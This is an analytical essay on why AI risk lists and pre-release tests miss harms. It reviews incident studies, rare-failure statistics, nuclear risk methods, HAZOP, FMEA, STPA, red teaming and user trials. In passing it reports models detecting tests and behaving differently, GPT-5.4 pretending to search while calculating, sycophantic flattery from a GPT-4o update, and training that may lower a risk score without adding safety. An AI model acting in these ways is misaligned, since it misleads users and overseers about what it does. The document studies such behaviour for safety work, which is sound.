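The argument shows how a list could miss a harm, but not how often that happens. The incident study by Li and colleagues provides some evidence. Two researchers coded the 499 incidents by hand. They started with the harms named in earlier taxonomies, including DeepMind's, and revised the categories when the incidents did not fit. They ended up with 41 harms and 14 failure modes, which they grouped by the stage at which the failure arose.

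| Stage | Incidents | Share of the 499 | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198 incidents) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an incident can involve several failures.

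Most of the incidents harmed non-users. The most common harm was to people's autonomy, largely through impersonation, and in all but one of these cases the victim was not the user. Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model on its own mostly protects its users.

An earlier study of 639 incidents, by Velázquez and colleagues, found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier study covered all kinds of AI. The difference may also be partly due to method, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents.

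Two results suggest that existing lists name most harms. Only one of the 41 harms, "overburdening ecosystems", did not appear in the literature the team reviewed. The researchers coded only six incidents, about 1%, as "unanticipated use", meaning the developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of the system.

Both numbers probably overstate how complete the lists are. The researchers began with existing categories and counted a harm as new only if it fitted none of them. They recorded at most the two most severe harms per incident, so a milder, less familiar third harm would have been left out. They also chose not to guess whether an incident might contribute to a larger cumulative harm.

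The figure for unanticipated use is even weaker evidence, because news reports seldom reveal what a developer expected. The code also covers only unexpected uses, so it leaves out unexpected harms from ordinary use, such as the GPT-4o update flattering people who were using ChatGPT in the usual way. It also leaves out risks that a developer listed but did not test.

Other researchers have looked for gaps by comparing lists. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that if an organisation takes its own categories and checks which other lists include them, it can never discover a category that it lacks. It has to start from someone else's list. Eticas started from the twelve risk areas for generative AI published by NIST, the American standards agency, and found that its own taxonomy covered seven directly, four partially and one, intellectual property, not at all.

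*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) gave a language model 100 mentions of AI risk from companies' annual reports and had it create its own labels instead of using existing categories. The labels for the 96 usable mentions fell into eight themes, none of which suggested a category missing from the Observatory's fixed list of ten. This supports the list, but only for risks that companies choose to tell their investors about.

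La Malfa and colleagues found larger gaps when they compared their 15 categories with ten established classifications. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, but none fully covered "operational failures" or "strategic failures", and most did not cover them at all. However, the team judged the matches itself. Both categories also mainly concern harm to the organisation that uses the agent, which some of the older classifications may have left out because their purpose was to protect the public.

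On this evidence, the established lists include most of the broad kinds of harm that people have noticed. But comparing the lists cannot reveal a harm that all of them omit, and many of them build on one another. The MIT group adapted DeepMind's taxonomy, Li and colleagues built partly on DeepMind's categories, and La Malfa and colleagues extended Li and colleagues' taxonomy. A company that consulted all three would therefore get fewer than three independent opinions.

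### Risks that fall between categories

According to Koessler and Schuett, people who design risk taxonomies usually want each risk to belong to exactly one category. This makes counting easier but hides combinations of risks. Rao and colleagues told their language model to put each incident in one of seven areas "without overlap". To test the model, they had it sort the MIT repository's entries, and it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements were not clear mistakes. One entry describes how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and private data. The model filed it under misinformation and the MIT group filed it under discrimination, but either label leaves out two of the three dangers.

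Tests can have the same problem. In the earlier example of the paracetamol syrup, someone testing for misinformation before the syrup changed would have found correct answers, and someone testing for overreliance might have seen little harm in a parent trusting an app that was always right. The danger came from misinformation and overreliance together, and it was neither tester's job to examine the combination.

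Li and colleagues allowed several failure modes per incident, so they could identify harms caused by a combination of failures. When people submitted invented legal cases to a court, the model had made up the cases and the person filing them had not checked them. Preventing either failure would have prevented the harm. If a database recorded only "hallucination", its readers would conclude that only the model needed fixing.

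Examining every combination of risks becomes impractical as the list grows. The MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs, which a team could discuss in a few weeks. The 1,725 individual entries form almost 1.5 million pairs.

A well-structured list can still help people find risks that nobody has described. Koessler and Schuett describe a DeepMind table that crosses the technical reasons an AI system might pursue the wrong goals with the ways this could end in catastrophe. The researchers had found no published scenario for some cells, and these gaps showed where to look next. Koessler and Schuett also recombine the categories of a general classification of global catastrophes, in which the only AI example was weapons. They arrive at a scenario where the food supply fails because people have trusted AI to run all of it.

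### Coverage against detail

Broad categories can let a list cover almost everything, but they give testers little guidance. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify workplace AI risks using three taxonomies. With the MIT taxonomy, 52% of the answers went into a single domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Some clustering was likely because the scenarios all involved AI agents at work, but a developer would not know from such a broad category what to test first.

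Too much detail causes different problems. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, a model allowed to invent its own labels produced 107 for 96 mentions, including separate labels for "AI fraud exposure" and "generative AI fraud risk". Anyone using such a list to follow trends from year to year would first have to merge the duplicates. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing applications built on language models, sensibly advises splitting a category only if its parts need different remedies. Wrong doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen can share an entry if the remedy for both is to refer the user to the packet. Questions about doses from a user planning an overdose need a separate entry because they require a different response.

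The level of detail in a list of risks can also change which ones receive attention. Koessler and Schuett note that dividing a risk into smaller ones gives each a lower rating. Suppose a company tests for any risk it expects to injure at least 100 people a year, and it expects bad medical advice to injure 400. If it replaces that entry with 20 narrower ones, each with 20 expected injuries, none will qualify for testing, although the expected total is still 400.

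*Measuring What Matters* also advises developers to concentrate on concrete, present-day harms, which is reasonable for a small team that has to release a product next month. But a company that had followed this advice strictly in 2023 would have left chatbot-related delusions off its list, because Østergaard's warning was then based on little more than intuition. Developers could compromise, with little extra work, by keeping a second list of suspected harms and checking every few months whether the evidence for any of them has grown.

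### When a long list looks complete

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies, because an organisation with no structured way of looking for risks will probably miss some. They also warn that a taxonomy is rarely comprehensive. They advise companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and review them regularly, for example every three or six months. Checklists similarly tend to miss "unknown unknowns". Open-ended questions can help, but they take more expertise to answer.

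Koessler and Schuett add that any technique can create a false sense of security when the people using it lack the right skills or knowledge. Citing their paper, Ziosi and colleagues warn more pointedly that a taxonomy may convey "a misleading sense of completeness" where data are lacking. The danger probably grows with the length of the list, because a list of five chatbot risks is obviously incomplete, while a reviewer who has worked through 300 may stop looking for others.

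A company could test whether a long list of known risks makes reviewers less likely to find others. It could give the same product to two groups of reviewers, one with the list and one without it, and count the risks each group found that were not on the list. If the group with the list found fewer, the company could ask reviewers to write down their own ideas before seeing it.

### Who chooses the names

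Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that gaps in risk lists reflect choices as well as oversights. They say taxonomies "are not neutral" because institutions with their own incentives build them for particular purposes. The way a list describes a risk affects which harms get priority and who has to deal with them.

A family doctor in the study by La Malfa and colleagues gave the example of an AI system prescribing the wrong medicine. The doctor found that the MIT taxonomy emphasised the technical failure, a second taxonomy emphasised data and privacy, and the workplace taxonomy emphasised the danger to the patient. A hospital might send the first description to an engineer, the second to a privacy officer and the third to a clinician.

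Practical rules for writing lists can also cause them to miss risks. *Measuring What Matters* recommends basing definitions on existing laws and standards where possible, which favours harms that the law already recognises. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* leaves out copyright and patent questions because an audit of a system cannot measure them. Each decision makes sense for the list's purpose, but a developer that reuses the list may not know what it leaves out or why.

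People who never use a system are especially easy to leave out of these lists. Li and colleagues observe that such people often have only slow, indirect ways to seek a remedy, such as suing the developer, so companies have little incentive to study harm to them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their three sources lack the views of users, affected communities and civil society groups.

Domino and Weedon apply their criticism to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, arguing that talk of a "rogue" agent drew attention away from the people who designed the exercise and from questions of accountability. That is a fair criticism of much of the coverage, but blaming the model is not always a way to avoid accountability. Anthropic at first attributed its own similar incidents mainly to operational failures, and later withdrew that explanation.

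Every list has to leave something out, so leaving out a risk is not necessarily a mistake. Outsiders can judge the choice only if they know who wrote the list, whom the writers consulted and what they chose to exclude. Publishing the rejected entries, with a sentence of explanation for each, would take a developer very little work and would make it harder to claim later that nobody had thought of those risks.

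## Estimating what tests and lists have not seen

A model that passes every test may still fail in use, and a list of harms with no obvious gaps may still be incomplete. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate what is missing. Some estimate how rare a failure must be to have escaped testing, and others estimate how many kinds of harm are missing from a list. The estimates of rare failures are more reliable because a developer can always run more tests, whereas nobody can draw a random sample of future harms.

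### The rule of three

Suppose a developer tests a model on n prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share p of all prompts, and each test is an independent random draw from them, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the tests, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

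(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three", which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Even a low bound can still allow many failures when multiplied by the scale of use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. The last column assumes one billion queries a day.

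| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still compatible with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

After 100,000 tests without a failure, a developer with no other evidence cannot rule out 30,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower or zero.

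The formula also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed that their automated search would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten undiscovered kinds. This raised the bound from 3/n to about 20/n, or 0.003%. The search found nothing new, but it could have missed a kind of misbehaviour that occurred almost 29,000 times in a billion conversations.

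### When test prompts differ from real ones

The bound of 3/n holds only for prompts like the ones tested. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests without a failure, all of them short conversations, but 1% of real conversations are very long and the model fails in one of every 100 of those. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that is 100,000 failures, more than three times the maximum of 30,000 calculated from the bound.

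Small differences in wording can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully with the original wording and about a one-in-five chance with a paraphrase.

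The most direct remedy is to test models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. This also made it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests.

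OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some were much worse. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can fix.

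For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were better for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, but at a billion messages a day, such behaviour could still occur nearly 5,000 times daily.

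### Forecasting the worst prompt

The rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a fail, so it does not measure how close a pass came to being a failure. Angell and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model 313 plainly harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

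Jones and colleagues use these hidden probabilities to forecast failures that testers have not yet seen:

1. For each of m test prompts, estimate p, the chance that the model produces the harmful output.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. About i/m of all prompts should score at least as high as the i-th of these. Call this share S.
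4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten points. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of rare floods, implies that the most extreme points often lie close to such a line.
5. Extend the line. Among n prompts after release, the worst should be roughly a one-in-n prompt, so set S = 1/n, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the result back into a probability.

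On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor. In an invented example, the one-in-100 prompt has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the harmful output and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a 10⁻⁴ chance, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the one-in-10,000 prompt and 1.8 for the one-in-100,000 prompt, which would produce the harmful output about once in 60 attempts. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful output.

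Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. In a broader set of comparisons, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts, they report that 72% were this close. The average error in that set was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

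These results come from deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments but have not shown that it does. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users send different kinds of prompts.

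Later work suggests that this second limit is serious. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of only 2,050 prompts.

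They trace such errors partly to tails that are not straight and partly to rare kinds of prompt missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. No method of fitting the line can fix this if ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

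Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself until its worst failures fall on the line used to forecast them. This training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to protect a password, but only about threefold on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

### Measuring very small probabilities

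Forecasting requires estimating p for each prompt, which takes a lot of computation when p is tiny. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, but a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways.

Angell and colleagues instead build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the real model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful answer 20% of the time and the real model writes it 0.002% of the time, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the real model's failure rate. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the real model repeatedly. It requires access to the model's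 internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.4.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method breaks one small probability into several larger ones. For example, it might find the prompts that produce the longest 10% of answers, search near those for the longest 10% again, and repeat the search once more. Three such steps reach answers with a probability of one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Because a formula generates their prompts, they caution that the results can be used to compare models under the same conditions but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

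An estimate of zero is especially suspect. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events in small models with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some existing methods often returned zero because they found no prompt that triggered the event. The best method also depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised each kind of mistake. A method that tended to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a developer might if a missed failure could kill someone.

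### How many kinds of harm are missing

All these methods start with a known failure, such as revealing a password. Ecologists use two formulas to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and the same formulas can estimate how many kinds of harm a list lacks. Both rely on the rarest entries. If many species turn up only once, the survey has probably missed others.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If N is the number of incidents and f₁ is the number of categories that contain exactly one incident:

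chance of a new kind ≈ f₁/N

This is because, if we compare each incident with all the others, only the f₁ incidents that are alone in their categories have no other of their kind. A share f₁/N of the incidents would therefore have looked new.

The Chao1 estimate gives a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds. It also uses f₂, the number of categories with exactly two incidents:

unseen kinds ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

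If incidents of each kind occur at random, with λ expected in the sample, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are the sums of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2 over all kinds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first sum is at least the square of the second divided by twice the third. The two are equal if every kind is equally common. Otherwise, the true number of unseen kinds tends to be higher than this bound.

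In a hypothetical database of 500 incidents, six categories contain one incident each and four contain two each. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is 6/500, or 1.2%. The estimated number of unseen kinds is at least 6²/(2 × 4) = 4.5.

### Why these estimates are weaker for AI harms

People decide where one kind of AI harm ends and another begins, whereas beetles belong to species whether or not anyone counts them. An editor could therefore change the lower bound by redrawing categories, without any new evidence about the world. In the invented database, merging two of the single-incident categories leaves four singles and five pairs, which lowers the bound from 4.5 to 1.6. Splitting one of the original pairs into two singles instead gives eight singles and three pairs, which raises the bound to 10.7.

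Coding incidents can also require guesswork. In their study of 499 incidents, Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine when a report did not show whether anyone had been harmed. In one report, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they assumed the decision was wrong. Other coders might have chosen a different harm or none.

Both formulas also assume that each incident is an independent random draw, but one shocking case sends reporters looking for similar ones. A category that would have held one incident may then hold five, which makes the list look more complete than it is. Good–Turing also leaves out the slow harms that incident databases miss, because it estimates only the chance that the next *reported* incident will be new.

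New products can also make new kinds of harm possible while existing ones are being counted. A survey of past chatbot incidents provides little evidence about harms from AI agents that did not exist at the time. Even a perfect count of the harms from 2023 could not have shown how many new kinds would follow.

A high estimate is still useful because it is a sign that a list is far from complete, even by its own categories. A low estimate is weak reassurance, and it doesn't measure severity, so the 1.2% could refer to a minor new kind of harm or a catastrophic one.

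### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have worked with incomplete lists for decades. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* explains how they use probabilistic risk assessment to identify the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate the probability of each. In a simplified example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000, so this sequence damages the core once in a million years. Analysts add the probabilities of all such sequences to get the total risk.

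An accident sequence that nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated risk, so omissions can only make that figure too low. Nuclear analysts call this problem completeness uncertainty and distinguish it from uncertainty about the numbers in the calculation and about whether the model of the plant is right.

When nuclear risk analysts know that an assessment leaves out a hazard, such as earthquakes, they can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its risk and check whether it would change the decision. They generally do not try to calculate a probability for accident sequences that nobody has imagined. Instead, they rely on safety margins and several independent layers of protection, such as a containment building that holds in radioactive material however the accident started.

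AI developers could easily copy the treatment of known omissions. A developer that has not tested long conversations could assume, as in the earlier example, that they make up 1% of use and that one in 100 goes wrong. If the resulting 100,000 failures a day would be unacceptable, the developer would have to test long conversations before launch or limit their length.

Unknown omissions are harder to estimate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends leaving an ample buffer for them, but its size is difficult to judge because engineers cannot yet divide a neural network into parts with recorded failure rates, as they can divide a power station into pumps and valves. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers and researchers have so far made comparatively little use of established risk analysis methods for the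 most advanced AI.

Some protections work even when nobody has predicted the cause of an accident. A developer can cut an agent's network access or withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. These measures limit further damage but cannot undo a false belief a user has already formed or restore a skill a profession has lost.

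## Methods for finding unlisted risks before release

A statistical estimate can show that a list of risks is probably incomplete, but not which risks are missing. To find the missing risks, safety engineers work through a description of a system, looking for ways the system could cause harm. Developers can also ask the people a system might affect, have language models suggest harms, let testers try whatever they like, or watch volunteers use the system for several weeks. Some of these methods have found risks that nobody seems to have published before. However, there is very little evidence on how many of the predicted harms later happen.

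### Guidewords and what-if questions

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a group exercise dating from the 1970s and common in process industries such as chemicals. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes a version for systems that learn from data. The team divides the system into parts, each with a function, and lists the attributes of each part that could vary. It then combines each attribute with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "as well as", and asks what could cause each departure from the design and what effects it would have.

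Suppose the part is a companion chatbot's reply to a personal problem, and the attribute is sympathy. "No sympathy" suggests a cold answer to someone in distress, "more sympathy" suggests flattery, and "as well as" might suggest a reply that comforts the user and also tells her to cut off a friend. The guidewords prompt ideas only about listed attributes, so a team that listed accuracy and speed but not sympathy would find none of these.

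*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that the number of combinations can grow very quickly and that the results depend greatly on the analysts. A system with 20 parts, five attributes for each part and seven guidewords has 700 deviations to review, which would take about 58 hours of meetings at five minutes each. General-purpose AI also lacks a fixed set of functions to divide up. *ARGOS* (2026) makes this objection about robots that follow open-ended spoken requests, where a new request can create a danger that no list of functions covers.

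The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is a looser form of guided brainstorming. Prompts such as "amount" and "timing" lead to questions like "What if someone talks to the chatbot for six hours every night?" or "What if we withdraw a model that people are attached to?" It suits an early design that nobody can yet divide into parts, but it depends more on the participants' imagination.

### Working backward from a harm and forward from a component

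The fishbone method starts with a harm, which analysts write at the head of a fish-shaped diagram. They draw a bone for each category of cause and keep asking why. If the harm is "a user stops seeing friends", the bone for product design might lead to a nightly notification, then to a target for daily use, and then to the way the company pays its managers. Koessler and Schuett recommend the method because it is simple and takes little time. They caution that it cannot represent feedback loops, such as loneliness leading to heavy use that deepens the loneliness. Because analysts must name the harm first, the method is better at finding unlisted causes than unlisted harms.

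In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the components of a system, or the steps of a process, and list the ways each could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a text-to-image product. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such systems. One of their analyses covered the preparation of training data, in which filters remove sexual images, non-English text and other unwanted material. It identified 22 failure modes, 12 with clear social or ethical consequences. At least one was new, to the team's knowledge. The filter for non-English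 text might also remove new English words or words that only certain social groups use, and the product might then fail to understand artists from those groups. Someone testing the finished model would have trouble spotting this without knowing which words to try.

FMEA is weakest where every component works as designed. In the earlier paracetamol syrup example, neither the chatbot nor the warning on the box failed in the usual sense.

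### STPA and a companion chatbot

The engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that the method covers unsafe interactions between components that each function correctly. Analysts model the system as a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or software. Each controller sends control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback.

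*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the four steps of STPA to AI. The following invented example applies them to a companion chatbot that remembers past conversations.

Analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent. For the chatbot, these could be a user's death or injury, the breakdown of their relationships, and the loss of their ability to judge their own situation. Traditional STPA concentrates on losses such as death and damage to property, but Rismani and colleagues include social harms. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) also extends STPA, to psychological harm from self-driving vehicles. The analysts then name hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that the chatbot keeps reinforcing a false belief that the user may act on.

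The second step is to draw the control loop. The product team controls the chatbot through its training, its memory and the rules for launching it, and the chatbot influences the user through its replies. The user's messages give feedback to the chatbot, while ratings and usage figures give feedback to the team. These roles can change. Rismani and colleagues found that a hospital alarm system effectively controls doctors if the hospital requires them to follow it. A user who starts by giving the chatbot instructions may also end up following its advice.

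Third, the analysts consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. One control action for this chatbot is to question the user's account of events.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The chatbot accepts a repeated accusation against a colleague without asking for evidence |
| Present but harmful | The chatbot doubts a user who is describing real abuse, and she stops looking for help |
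| Badly timed | The chatbot first asks for evidence after the user has confronted the colleague |
| Wrong duration | The chatbot raises a doubt once and drops it when the user objects |

The second row is a good reason to do the exercise in full, because a developer that considered only the first row might train the chatbot to question everyone.

Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur. Here, the product team sees the user's ratings and return visits, both of which may rise as she becomes dependent, but doesn't know whether she is sleeping or still seeing her friends. The team could therefore believe that the product was helping her. The analysis might lead to a requirement that the company survey volunteers about sleep and friendships before launch, and decide in advance which results would delay the launch. Rismani and colleagues also tell analysts to consider changes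 in what a system can do, so a longer memory would be a reason to repeat the analysis.

The analysts who draw the diagram decide what it includes. If they include only the company and its users, they may overlook the colleague, who never used the chatbot but now faces a false accusation. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the result, and that describing every relationship as control and feedback captures social influence poorly. They suggest having several different analysts do the work and comparing their lists.

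### What STPA has found

In the image-generator study, Rismani and colleagues ran STPA on the same three stages as FMEA: preparing the data, combining the model with its filters, and using the product. They found some of the same problems as with FMEA, but also found problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send their filtering rules to the product team too late for it to use them. A checklist for testing the model would not include this delay, and companies seldom publish such internal failures.

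The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, which is little time for a large developer. But the same person led the work with both methods, so ideas from one could have helped with the other. The team describes the results as a proof of concept. It checked whether its findings were already in the literature or the media, but not whether they later came true.

Their 2024 work on a warning system for sepsis in premature babies gives a clearer example of what component tests miss. The model could be acceptably accurate when tested alone, but a doctor who misread an alert or trusted it too much could still make the wrong diagnosis.

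STPA has had some encouraging results in older industries. Ossi Teikari, who compared hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that in some systems STPA found faults that traditional methods had missed. According to lecture slides by HyungJun Kim, two people using STPA on an American missile defence system found so many flaws in three months that its deployment was delayed by six months, even though the system had already been through standard analysis. Neither example shows what another three months with an older method would have found.

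### Scenarios from people who might be affected

Companies often write scenarios by choosing two uncertain trends and combining them into four possible futures. Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies examine such futures for catastrophic risks. They note that the technique gives no guidance on which trends to choose.

It also matters who writes the scenarios. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023) argues that foresight by experts alone is prone to bias, and uses large-scale scenario writing to collect more varied ideas about the impacts of generative AI on news. People who work in an institution know things that a model developer does not. For example, the editor of a small magazine knows how many stories the staff can read in a week, and so could see the danger in a tool that lets anyone write one in a minute. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025)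 goes further and uses scenarios to work out who should do what about each harm.

Scenarios written to identify risks can be vivid and persuasive even if they are unlikely. Koessler and Schuett, citing an international standard on risk assessment, report little evidence that such scenarios occur. Developers can use them to decide what to investigate but should not treat them as forecasts.

### Tools that suggest harms

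*RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that prompt developers to think about harm during design. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a proposed system could harm different people. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects unwanted consequences of digital technologies from online articles. RiskLens itself is a newer tool for applying past incidents to new systems.

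Farsight displays reports of similar incidents while a developer writes a prompt for an application. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. *Farsight* (2024) reports a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, in which the tool improved their ability to anticipate harms on their own. This is useful because developers may keep the habit, but the study assessed the quality of their ideas, not whether the harms occurred. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that people who already care about responsible AI are more likely to volunteer for such studies, and that earlier studies did not control for motivation, so developers who regard the exercise as paperwork may gain less from it.

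Aviation has many real reports that can be used to check a model's suggestions. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) generated hazard scenarios from reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, then compared each scenario with the closest report in a separate test set. One of its measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of factors two cases share by the number that appear in either. If a scenario and a report have ten distinct factors between them and share six, they score 0.6.

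A high score shows that a scenario is realistic. But a real hazard that no pilot has ever reported would score badly, so tools of this kind are most useful for finding risks that somebody has described and a particular developer has left off its list.

### Open-ended red teaming

Red teams often receive a list of dangers to test, but in open-ended red teaming they may pursue any danger they find. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend this approach specifically for discovering unforeseen risks in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. A user could give it facts relevant to biological weapons during a conversation, whereas developers might have assumed that a model could help with such weapons only if it had learned those facts in training. A red team that noticed this would change the company's whole analysis of the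 danger.

They advise developers to use both internal and outside teams with enough expertise, time and access, and not to suppress what outsiders find. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends that future standards require companies to explain how they look for new risks and why they chose their techniques.

Simulated users can make the search cheaper. *TherapyProbe* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plays one of 12 invented patients and adapts to a mental health chatbot's replies. A search program explores different turns the conversation could take, favouring those that lead to severe failures, such as the chatbot ignoring an indirect hint of suicidal thoughts. Another model identifies the failures using a fixed taxonomy, so the system can find new routes to known failures more easily than new kinds of failure.

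*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) also simulated users and found risk that built up over a conversation instead of appearing in one catastrophic reply. The danger of the chatbot's behaviour depended strongly on the combination of a user's psychiatric vulnerability and what that user wanted from the conversation, so a checklist that covered the two separately could miss dangerous combinations.

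### Trials that last for weeks

A trial with real users is the most direct way to look for harms that build up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations with representative numbers of people are uncommon beyond basic red teaming, partly because realistic tests are slow and expensive. The 28-day ChatGPT study by Phang, Lampe and colleagues shows that such a trial is feasible, although ChatGPT had already been released.

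A company could randomly give volunteers either its new model or its current one and measure their loneliness with a questionnaire. With about 400 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. Detecting a rare harm would take so many more people that the trial would in effect be a limited release. For example, if 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania with the current model and the new one doubled that rate, the company would need about 34,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

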